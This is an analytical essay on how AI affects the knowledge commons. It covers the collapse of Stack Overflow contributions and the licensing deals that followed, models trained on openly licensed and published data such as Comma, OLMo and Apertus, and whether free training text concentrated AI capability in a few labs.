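*Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a blog post written in reply, calls the paper's premise shaky and doubts that many projects depend on this connection with their users. The paper cites a survey that partly supports this criticism, estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by letting employees work on it. A company that relies on a database will keep paying engineers to maintain it whether or not anyone reads the manual. Koren and colleagues can answer that the reward they describe includes reputation, which matters to unpaid programmers too. The prediction is therefore most plausible for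 small independent projects. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* raises the worry that "the next Linux" might never appear if the people who run those projects give up.

The numbers are also less certain than the mechanism. No one has measured how readily users swap one open-source package for another, so the authors borrowed a value from a study of video games sold between 1994 and 2002. They used experiments with early coding assistants to infer how readily people switch to AI. If people found it harder to switch to AI than to switch packages, users would gain overall in the model. The authors assume the opposite, which is reasonable because an agent usually gives people the same package in a different way.

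More seriously, the model holds the cost of publishing a package fixed. Under its formula, the number of packages wouldn't fall if AI also cut that cost by 70%. Agents can already write documentation and fix routine bugs, so part of the cost must be falling. But maintainers still have to decide which changes to accept, and that work has been growing.

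## What happened to contributions at Stack Overflow

AI may yet shrink open source, but at Stack Overflow new contributions have already nearly stopped. Programmers asked about 109,000 questions there in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

### Why people answered

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened Stack Overflow to the public in September 2008. Anyone could ask or answer a programming question, and users voted on both questions and answers. Upvotes moved answers up the page and earned their authors reputation points, which some employers treated as evidence of skill. Many people also answered because strangers on the site had once helped them. Contributors published under a share-alike licence, as Wikipedia's editors do.

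Stack Overflow belonged to a business, unlike Wikipedia and arXiv. The Dutch company Prosus bought it for $1.8 billion in June 2021 (PPC Land, 2026), so other people had made a lot of money from unpaid answers before ChatGPT existed. But any programmer could still read the answers for free.

The site holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The company let anyone download the whole archive, and AI developers did, including those who built the Pile and LLaMA. The text suited chatbots because each page was a question followed by answers. Meta's researchers also sorted the answers by votes before training LLaMA, so they used the readers' judgements as well as the writers' work.

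### The first six months of ChatGPT

Posting was already falling in 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. The Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, Segmentfault, serve countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, although people can reach it through a VPN. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at in early 2023.

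The data cover 48 weeks before the launch and 25 weeks after it. In simplified form, the regression is

log(weekly posts) = site's usual level + that week's effect on all sites + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the launch, otherwise 0).

β measures how far Stack Overflow moved away from the other sites. It came to −0.163, and e^−0.163 is 0.85, so posting was on average 15% lower than the comparison sites would lead one to expect. The gap grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and it settled at around 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone the average fall was 10%, and only marginally significant, so answers must have fallen by more than 15%. In absolute terms, weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. At the pace of the previous six years, that would have taken nearly three years.

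del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites surely used ChatGPT too. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that the estimate also includes anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. This is a fair criticism, but the result did survive when the researchers allowed each site its own trend, and when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

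Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used traffic to other popular websites to predict how many people would have visited Stack Overflow without ChatGPT, and estimated that the site lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. The number of questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier.

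Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit programming forums that covered the same topics as Stack Overflow. They think Reddit's stronger social bonds protected it, because a chatbot can replace answers more easily than social contact. Ibrahim and Zaki found the same stability outside programming. They compared 26 Reddit advice forums with 90 hobby forums and could rule out a fall in posts of more than 3.4% over ChatGPT's first six months. But they had chosen advice forums on subjects such as law and personal finance because people went there for facts that a model could supply, so social bonds can't be the whole explanation for Reddit's stability.

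### Which posts disappeared

ChatGPT seems to have replaced good posts as well as careless or repetitive questions, which makes the loss to the commons more serious. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the votes posts had received after five weeks, they found that the proportions of good and bad posts had barely changed. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time contributors, about 22% among people who had contributed between 1 and 100 times before, and about 15% among those who had contributed more than 100 times.

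Burtch and colleagues concluded instead that newer users were leaving, based on a rise in the average age of the accounts asking questions. The two results may be compatible, because someone can open an account years before posting, and the figures by experience include answers as well as questions.

Both studies found that contributions fell more on subjects with plenty of public code to train on. Posts about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used languages, fell especially fast. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, may have increased as more people took an interest in AI.

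Over a longer period, the mix of questions shifted toward harder ones, a change that wasn't visible in the early votes. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, mostly because people stopped asking them about popular topics, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. But the total shrank so much that the number of advanced questions must have fallen too. If Python is typical of the site, people asked over 80% fewer advanced questions in late 2025 than in late 2022.

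### How much of the decline was AI

Questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT. Users had long complained that moderators closed questions too quickly and were harsh with beginners. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received unexplained negative scores. Around 2020, programmers also began moving to friendlier groups on Discord and Telegram, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* Some slowing was natural because the site had already answered many common questions and discouraged people from asking them again.

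The table compares PPC Land's yearly counts with a projection in which questions keep falling by 15% a year, the average rate between 2020 and 2022.

| Year | Questions asked | If the 2020–2022 decline had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | about 1,130,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | about 960,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | about 820,000 |

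The projection is deliberately pessimistic, since 2020 was an unusually busy pandemic year and questions fell by an average of only 8% a year from 2016 to 2022. It still gives more than seven times as many questions in 2025 as people asked. On this projection, the earlier decline would explain about two fifths of the questions lost since 2022. The counts omit deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

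AI is the obvious explanation for most of the rest. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of the more than 30,000 respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

Part of the decline was probably self-reinforcing, though. On the Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 hours to 12.83. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) points out that a slump in cryptocurrencies may account for part of the fall in questions. But whatever made people leave, the longer wait gave those who stayed another reason to try a chatbot.

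People who answer questions also gain less when fewer programmers see their answers. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

### The licensing deals and the protest

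Stack Overflow made a deal with Google in early 2024 that covered Google's Gemini models, and announced one with OpenAI on 6 May. According to OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), OpenAI would get the site's content through a data feed called OverflowAPI. In return, Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own products, and ChatGPT would show answers from the site with attribution. By April 2026 the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had also named Microsoft as a data partner, according to ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026).

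The money from these deals went to Stack Overflow, and so benefited its owner, Prosus. The companies didn't publish the prices, and contributors received no share. Like Wikimedia Enterprise, Stack Overflow sold delivery of openly licensed text. PPC Land argues that this gives it far less bargaining power than Reddit, whose posts carry no open licence and whose data licensing brought in $36 million in one quarter.

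Some contributors responded to the OpenAI deal by deleting or defacing their answers. They complained that nobody had asked for their consent, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The site suspended many of them, including an Epic Games designer whose case appears in TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. On at least one sister site, staff told volunteer moderators to suspend first-time offenders for 30 days without warning.

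The licence supported the company, because contributors can't withdraw an open licence after posting. Deleting answers would also have hurt other programmers more than OpenAI, since copies of the archive already existed elsewhere. But the protesters reasonably complained that the bargain had changed. They had offered free reuse in exchange for credit, and a model's output rarely credits the sources used in training. ChatGPT's attributed links would credit contributors only when it looked up an answer on the site.

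The company had also restricted access to its free data dumps, the downloadable copies of the archive. In spring 2023 it stopped uploading them to the Internet Archive, and it resumed only after contributors objected. In July 2024 it moved new dumps to its own site, where users must log in and confirm that they don't want the files for training a large language model. The dumps are still free, and researchers still use them. The condition does little to stop a lab that has older copies or a contract, but it could deter a university that wants to train an open model on recent answers. Noroozian and colleagues similarly warn that barriers against AI crawlers can shut out researchers and archives.

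Stack Overflow the company could do well even if its public site doesn't recover. It sells Stack Internal, a private knowledge system that Chandrasekar says more than 25,000 organisations use. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who responded to reports of the site's death by stressing that public questions and answers were only one part of the business. That is true, but the company's success would do little for the commons if nobody contributed to the public site.

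### Fewer answers to learn from

A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot usually leaves no public record of the solution. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could reduce the supply of text that later models need. The shortage should matter most for new software, which the existing archive doesn't cover. Burtch and colleagues add that the shortage could undermine the licensing deals, since customers would be paying for access to a site with few new answers.

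Some of the answers people still post may come partly from AI. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's launch, but words typical of language models have since become more common across the Stack Exchange network. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) attributes part of the rise to regular authors who had posted before the launch. They may have used AI to write or polish their answers, or they may have picked up its vocabulary.

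So far, coding models have kept improving even as the flow of new questions has fallen by about 99%, and they are far more capable than they were in 2022. An agent can now read a package's documentation and source code, run its own solution and check whether it works, so it depends less on examples people have written. These methods help less with knowledge that comes from experience, such as which of two working designs will be harder to maintain.

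Labs also have a private replacement for the lost questions, because people now put them to ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Users often attach their own code, and their next message may show whether the answer worked. Where its terms and the user's settings allow, a lab can train on these conversations, which may be more useful than a public question that nobody followed up. But only the company that runs the chatbot can see them, which favours the labs with the most users over universities and new competitors. Other programmers can't find the answers or correct them.

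Stack Overflow is testing a way to make some of this knowledge public again. Stack Overflow for Agents, now in beta, lets AI agents share solutions and check one another's. If it succeeds, the archive could start growing again, with agents writing much of the new material.

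## What can be built from open data alone

AI labs keep their users' conversations private, but much of the text that trained their early models is still free to download. If access to that text were the main obstacle to building a frontier model, a university or non-profit could train on it and come close to the frontier. Several have tried, and they publish their training data so that anyone can inspect and reuse it. Their models are the closest thing to a test of how capable a model developers can build from the commons without a large company's resources.

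### Published data and openly licensed data

Publishing a dataset doesn't make its contents openly licensed. *Dolma* (2024) describes three trillion tokens of English web pages, papers, code, books and social media posts, which its developers released under the ODC-By licence. That licence, which FineWeb also uses, covers only the collection, but Baack and colleagues report that many people think it covers Dolma's text too.

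*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard, accepting text only if it is in the public domain or its owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This standard allows Wikipedia's share-alike licence but rules out non-commercial licences. It also excludes collections in which someone other than the owner may have attached the licence, and text written by models trained on unlicensed work.

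Developers who publish unlicensed training text take a risk that more secretive developers avoid, because rightsholders can see exactly what they used. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists several projects that lost data or models this way. For example, Books3 was removed because of a takedown notice, and the Dutch model GEITje was withdrawn because of complaints about its training data.

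### Models trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Filtering left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, slightly less than GPT-3's dataset in 2020. Most of what they discarded was code. Licences had already ruled out much of the available text. The researchers could use the full text of only about one arXiv paper in eight, and 52 Common Crawl releases yielded 58 gigabytes of usable, openly licensed pages.

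With so little of the ordinary web available, they relied more on text written by volunteers. Stack Exchange supplied 13.5% of their training mixture, compared with 2% of LLaMA's. Wikimedia's English-language sites supplied 8.6%, compared with 4.5% from Wikipedia in LLaMA. They trained on both sources six times. Developers who respect licences may therefore owe more to unpaid contributors than other developers do.

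To measure the effect of the licence restriction, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on their filtered, openly licensed data averaged 40.8 on tests of knowledge and common sense, and the one trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7. Most of the difference came from two tests about everyday situations. On MMLU, a set of academic exam questions, the model trained on openly licensed data did slightly better. Both results fit the contents of the Common Pile, which has many research papers but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

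They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Model | Training tokens | Training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | openly licensed | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | includes unlicensed text | 53.4 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | openly licensed | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | includes unlicensed text | 55.8 |
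| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | includes unlicensed text | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | includes unlicensed text | 71.3 |

With the same amount of training, Comma performed about as well as models that used unlicensed text. This is a real achievement, but the comparison slightly favors Comma because the other models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Comma's developers could use filtering methods that had improved since then.

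Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs far better, but Alibaba trained it on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run used. Comma's developers didn't have enough openly licensed text to match that. They reached 2 trillion tokens by repeating their data, some sources up to 16 times, and they suspect that this hurt the model's performance. Licence restrictions therefore seem to do little harm in a small training run but much more in a large one, when the permitted text runs out.

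Common Corpus is larger, at about 2 trillion tokens, and covers many more languages. Pleias, a French start-up, built it mostly from public-domain material such as old books, newspapers and government documents, and added Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and permissively licensed code. Pleias trained two small models on it. The larger has 1.2 billion parameters and took 23,040 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $46,000 at $2 an hour.

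Langlais and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of other models of the same size. This is true of grammar, where the larger Pleias model scored 79.7% and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 79.9%. But on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the Pleias model scored 52.6% and Gemma scored 59.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so it had learned very little of what this test measures. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus is so far only large enough to train small models.

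In Kandpal and colleagues' small-scale test, a model trained on Common Corpus averaged 37.6, about three points below one trained on the Common Pile. However, the test was in English, and much of Common Corpus isn't. Even people committed to open licensing can disagree about which text qualifies. Kandpal and colleagues question some of Common Corpus's licences because Pleias found many of its scientific papers through OpenAlex, a catalogue that sometimes records licences wrongly.

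### Models trained on published web crawls

Other developers publish their data but include ordinary web pages, which gives them far more text. The best-known example is the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which they price at $2.75 million. These figures exclude most of the research behind the recipe and three more weeks of training on 224 chips that produced an improved version, Olmo 3.1. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open search agents, notes that even this was far more computing power than academic institutions typically have.

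Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips. The training text covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra reports only that its training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens, so Apertus may not be far behind in volume.

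When a site's robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the Apertus team removed that site's pages from older crawls too. This is close to what the news publishers want from Common Crawl. The team also altered the training method to stop the model from memorising passages, and reports that this worked even for text the model had seen 128 times.

Ettinger and colleagues tested these models alongside models whose weights are public but whose training data are not. The maths and code columns below give scores for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The other two columns give scores after that later training. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

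| Model | Training data | Maths (base) | Code (base) | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | published | 61.9 | 39.7 | 78.1 | 57.5 |
| K2-V2 70B | published | 72.9 | 38.4 | 70.3 | 64.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | published | 53.9 | 20.5 | 0.9 | 36.4 |
| Apertus 70B | published | 39.7 | 23.3 | 0.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | not published | no base model released | no base model released | 70.9 | 67.3 |
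| Qwen 2.5 32B | not published | 64.7 | 48.3 | 13.4 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | not published | 63.2 | 41.6 | 22.9 | 45.0 |

Olmo 3.1 and Qwen 3 both have 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3.1 does better on the competition problems and worse on science questions, so developers using only published data have come close to matching a good model of the same size from a large company. K2-V2, from the open research project LLM360, has more than twice as many parameters and does about as well.

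### Data, computing power and later training

A common rule of thumb gives the computing power that pretraining needs:

arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

By this rule, the longer Comma run took about 0.08 × 10²⁴ operations, Olmo 3 took 1.1 × 10²⁴, Apertus 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ and Qwen 3 32B took 6.9 × 10²⁴. Apertus used almost six times as much computing power as Olmo 3 and nearly as much as Qwen 3, but it performs far worse than both, so computing power alone doesn't explain the differences in performance.

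Some of this comes from the choice of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as Apertus, on a similar number of tokens, but its base model scores 62.0 in maths to Apertus's 39.7. Apertus's developers devoted much of its training to languages that these English tests don't cover, so the scores understate what the model can do. Olmo 3 matched Llama 3.1 in maths, and slightly beat it in code, with about a sixth of the computing power. Ettinger and colleagues put a lot of work into choosing which public text to repeat, and finished with 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and worked answers. For these skills, careful selection of public text made up for having much less computing power.

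Factual knowledge seems harder to get with limited computing power. On medical exam questions, Olmo 3's base model scores 53.8 and Llama 3.1's scores 72.3. A larger model trained on more text can store more facts, so this part of the gap is probably due to computing power, although the two models' data also differ.

Later training made the largest difference. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2's base model improved by 8 points in maths, while its AIME score after later training rose from 0.9 to 78.1. Qwen 2.5 had a slightly better base model than Olmo 3 but scored only 13.4 on AIME. Olmo 3.1 had extensive training in step-by-step reasoning, which Qwen 2.5 and Apertus mostly lacked. Its developers first trained it on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

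Ettinger and colleagues published the data for this stage too, so reaching Qwen 3's level didn't require any private user conversations. However, other models wrote some of the worked examples. Olmo may have picked up skills from models whose training data are secret, in which case it isn't quite as independent of the large companies as its published data suggest.

It is much harder to judge how much private material improves frontier models. OpenAI trains on user conversations and partners' content, and GitHub says that data on how people use Copilot improved its models. Open projects have begun looking for the kind of user data that labs with hundreds of millions of users have had for years. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus team will receive feedback that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton,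 choose to share.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training data, because the projects also differ from the labs and from one another in model size, number of training tokens, languages, staff and later training. The scores may also favour models with secret data, because outsiders can search Olmo's training text for test questions but not Qwen's. A proper experiment would give an open-data developer a frontier lab's budget, or have a frontier lab train one of its models on the Common Pile, but nobody is known to have done either.

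### How far behind the open-data models are in late 2026

Olmo 3.1 came out in December 2025, about eight months after Qwen 3. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of how far open-data models then lagged behind other downloadable models of their size. The frontier labs' models are much stronger. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes Ai2's previous generation of models as competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but those were two of OpenAI's cheaper models and are now years old.

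Olmo 3 is far behind the frontier models of late 2026. Its published scores don't include any of those models, so they can't show the exact gap. Olmo 3.1 gets about a fifth of the questions wrong in a competition for school pupils, but Claude helped a mathematician prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 2026. DeepTech reports that members of the community that maintains Lean have confirmed the computer-checked proof.

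This year's releases weren't meant to close that gap. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 designed them for researchers with modest hardware, so even the largest has less than a tenth of Olmo 3's parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests, almost the same as the 56.7 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Pretraining the largest took about a week on 128 chips, and pretraining the smallest took a day on eight.

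The Swiss AI Initiative has released Apertus 1.5, which adds step-by-step reasoning and can work with more than text. Reasoning was an obvious addition because the original model scored close to zero on AIME, a mathematics test. In *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that Apertus has passed four million downloads and found practical uses, but that weaknesses on important tasks still make it less competitive.

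Some open developers avoid the problem by starting from a large company's model. *Project Greenhouse* cites DR Tulu, a research agent whose developers published how they trained it to search. They began with an open-weight model whose pretraining data aren't fully available, so *Project Greenhouse* doesn't count DR Tulu as fully open.

### What the builders are trying to do

Most of these developers would accept falling short of the frontier because they have other aims. Kandpal and colleagues wanted to test whether openly licensed text could produce a good model. Ai2 wants scientists to be able to trace a model's answers back to its training data, which nobody outside the labs can do with a frontier model. The Apertus team wants to show that a developer can follow European rules and serve languages that other developers neglect. The projects have done well by these aims.

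Baack and colleagues, whose paper came out of a meeting of people who build open datasets, are more ambitious. They want to stop a handful of companies from having outsized control over language models and think open datasets can help smaller developers compete. Their paper, whose main contributors include Pleias co-founder Pierre-Carl Langlais, lists among the field's challenges how to open up data "without further cementing the market advantage of incumbents".

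Open datasets may well help the largest companies most. Common Corpus is free to Google as well as to universities, and Google has far more computing power to use it. The dataset may also give large companies documents they don't already have. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped, partly because Pleias gathered long PDFs that ordinary crawls tend to miss. A frontier lab can add those documents to its own crawl and its users' conversations, while a small developer who wants to use only openly licensed data may have little else to train on.

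## Whether free data concentrated capability in a few labs

Anyone can download Common Crawl, but only a few companies have trained frontier models. Some critics conclude that the commons helped those companies pull ahead. Whether that is true depends on what would have happened if the text had not been free, and people who agree on the facts often imagine different alternatives.

The most serious charge is that free data caused the concentration, so that more developers would be near the frontier today if the labs had had to pay for text. A milder view is that computing power caused the concentration and free data only permitted it. On this view, charging for text would have left much the same companies in front, but with higher costs. Others hold that free data reduced concentration, because newcomers could train models without first buying or collecting their own text.

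Concentration here means that only a few developers can train models at or near the level of today's best. This is separate from who profits, since all of those developers could be losing money.

### The paradox of open

*The Paradox of Open* (Keller and Tarkowski, 2021) described openness as "both a challenge to and an enabler of concentrations of power". Keller and Tarkowski had spent almost 20 years in the open movement, which promotes free licences and open access to knowledge. They published the essay to launch Open Future, a European think tank.

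The open movement grew up in opposition to publishers and entertainment companies, whose power came from controlling access to works. An open licence removes that control, but it also makes a work easier for anyone to exploit, and a company with more servers, engineers and users can exploit it more. Openness therefore does little to restrain a platform that profits from plentiful material. Keller and Tarkowski were thinking of companies like Facebook, since they wrote more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

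Tarkowski and Warso (2024) extended the argument to training data in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*. They expect the main winners to be the companies that did best in the previous wave of digital innovation, which already have computing power, private data and customers. Tarkowski and Valdelli add that others can't compete with the largest companies because of scaling laws, the pattern that larger training runs produce better models. Open Future's *Beyond the fetish of open* makes a stronger causal claim, that the ideology of the digital commons was "instrumental" in creating resources that dominant platforms could turn into power without giving anything back.

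James Boyle, a legal scholar and founding board member of Creative Commons, thinks the paradox rests on the wrong comparison. In *Misunderestimating openness*, he accepts that powerful companies get more out of open resources than weak ones do, but he doubts they would be any less powerful if every resource were proprietary. He also suggests that large open datasets may turn out to be vital for keeping barriers to entry low, because the alternative is a market divided into the data-rich and the data-poor. To address the power of platforms, he would rather use competition law, interoperability rules and privacy regulation than revise the idea of openness.

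Boyle's comparison is the right one for judging concentration. Suppose free text saves two rival labs $100 million each. The richer lab may earn far more from it, but the poorer one may have been unable to start without it. Free text can therefore narrow the gap between them even if the richer lab gains more. Two years after the original essay, Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) maintained that the paradox still held but acknowledged that open activists were divided about what to do.

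### Who owns the scarce input

The economist David Teece made the argument more precisely in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), where he tried to explain why inventors so often lose to imitators. The British company EMI launched the first CT scanner in the early 1970s but left the business within eight years. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing to use such a complicated machine, and EMI could offer far less of this than competitors such as General Electric.

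Teece's explanation is based on complements, inputs that are worth more when another input is cheap or plentiful. If rivals can easily copy an invention, its inventor can't charge much for it. But customers still need other things to use it, such as factories, distribution or service, so the profit goes to whoever owns the ones that competitors can't easily buy or build.

Anyone can copy public text, but to turn it into a model, a developer also needs chips, electricity, engineers and customers, which are all scarcer. Joel Spolsky, who later co-founded Stack Overflow, made a related point in 2002 when he wrote that smart companies try to make the complements of their own products cheap. AI labs didn't have to do this for text because volunteers and researchers had already made it free.

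Teece's argument is better at predicting who profits than how many can compete. A start-up with enough money can rent computing power from a cloud company. If chips are the scarcest input, the argument implies that the largest profits would go to the chipmaker Nvidia, with the labs as its customers. It also helps explain why the labs stopped publishing their methods, since a method that rivals can copy earns its inventor very little.

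*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that open source has historically helped new companies challenge incumbents in concentrated markets. But it also gives evidence that large firms have selectively released technology to steer a field towards their own tools while collecting improvements from outsiders.

### What a larger budget does with the same text

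In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, known as the Chinchilla formula after the model they went on to build:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable.

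Two developers could download the same 2 trillion free tokens, but one might be able to afford to train only a 7-billion-parameter model, the size of Comma, while the other could afford one with 700 billion parameters. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 700 billion |
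| Loss due to limited size | 0.183 | 0.038 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Total loss | 2.02 | 1.88 |
| Operations | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |

If the free supply doubled to 4 trillion tokens and both developers trained on all of it, each model's loss would fall by 0.026, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Both developers would also need twice as much computing. At roughly the rate Ai2 paid for Olmo 3, the extra training would cost the smaller developer about $210,000 and the larger one about $21 million. Even unlimited text would lower the small model's loss only to 1.87, almost exactly the large model's current loss.

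The developers could also use the same budgets to train models sized to suit the amount of text. By this formula, the smaller developer would do best with about 13 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, half of what is available for free. The larger one would do best with about 110 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, over six times what is available. More free text would therefore benefit the larger developer but make almost no difference to the smaller one. This illustrates the paradox of open and makes free text a complement of computing power in Teece's sense.

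These figures are only an illustration. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reported in 2024 that the published constants fit the original experiments poorly. The formula also treats all tokens alike, but a developer with more text to choose from can select the best of it, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Labs now train models of a given size on much more text than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run once trained. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that frontier models use up to 100 times the recommended amount.

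Patel and Han also measured how much improvements in data had contributed to progress. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. All the datasets were public, so a university could have benefited from them as early as a company could. This is fairly good evidence that free data helped smaller developers stay competitive.

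This may not hold near the frontier, though. The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, almost a million times fewer than the larger developer in the example used. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also point out that better model designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

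Published methods can favour a large budget too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. He illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that activates only part of a model for each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university that can afford only small training runs could read about such a method for free but gain very little from using it.

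### How many developers have kept up

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 publicly announced models above that threshold. Several came from companies that didn't exist when OpenAI built GPT-3, including Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI and Mistral, both founded in 2023. All of them could start with the same public web text, and the number of newcomers suggests that free data did not shut out competitors.

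But a developer that matched GPT-4's training run in 2025 was two years behind the frontier, and the next step cost much more. The number of developers that can reach any fixed level keeps growing, while the number that can reach the current best stays small. People who disagree about whether AI is becoming more open or more concentrated are often looking at different ones of these two numbers.

Access to computing power has changed far more than access to text. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) catalogued about 500 large AI computing systems. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share owned by universities and governments shrank. The cost of the leading system roughly doubled every year. About 75% of the capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. The catalogue covers only a fraction of the world's systems,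 so the exact shares are uncertain, but the shift toward company ownership is hard to doubt.

During those same years, public datasets became much larger and cleaner. Universities could download Dolma and FineWeb the same day Google could. They still fell behind, and the obvious reason is that they had less computing power. Smith and colleagues add that the largest companies build their own data centres and chips and combine them with their own products, which makes their position harder to copy.

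The best argument that free data caused some of the concentration is that, although open to everybody, it could give a lasting advantage to the few companies able to use it first. Those companies could build a good chatbot from public text and attract users. The users' conversations then gave them private data for the next model, which attracted more users.

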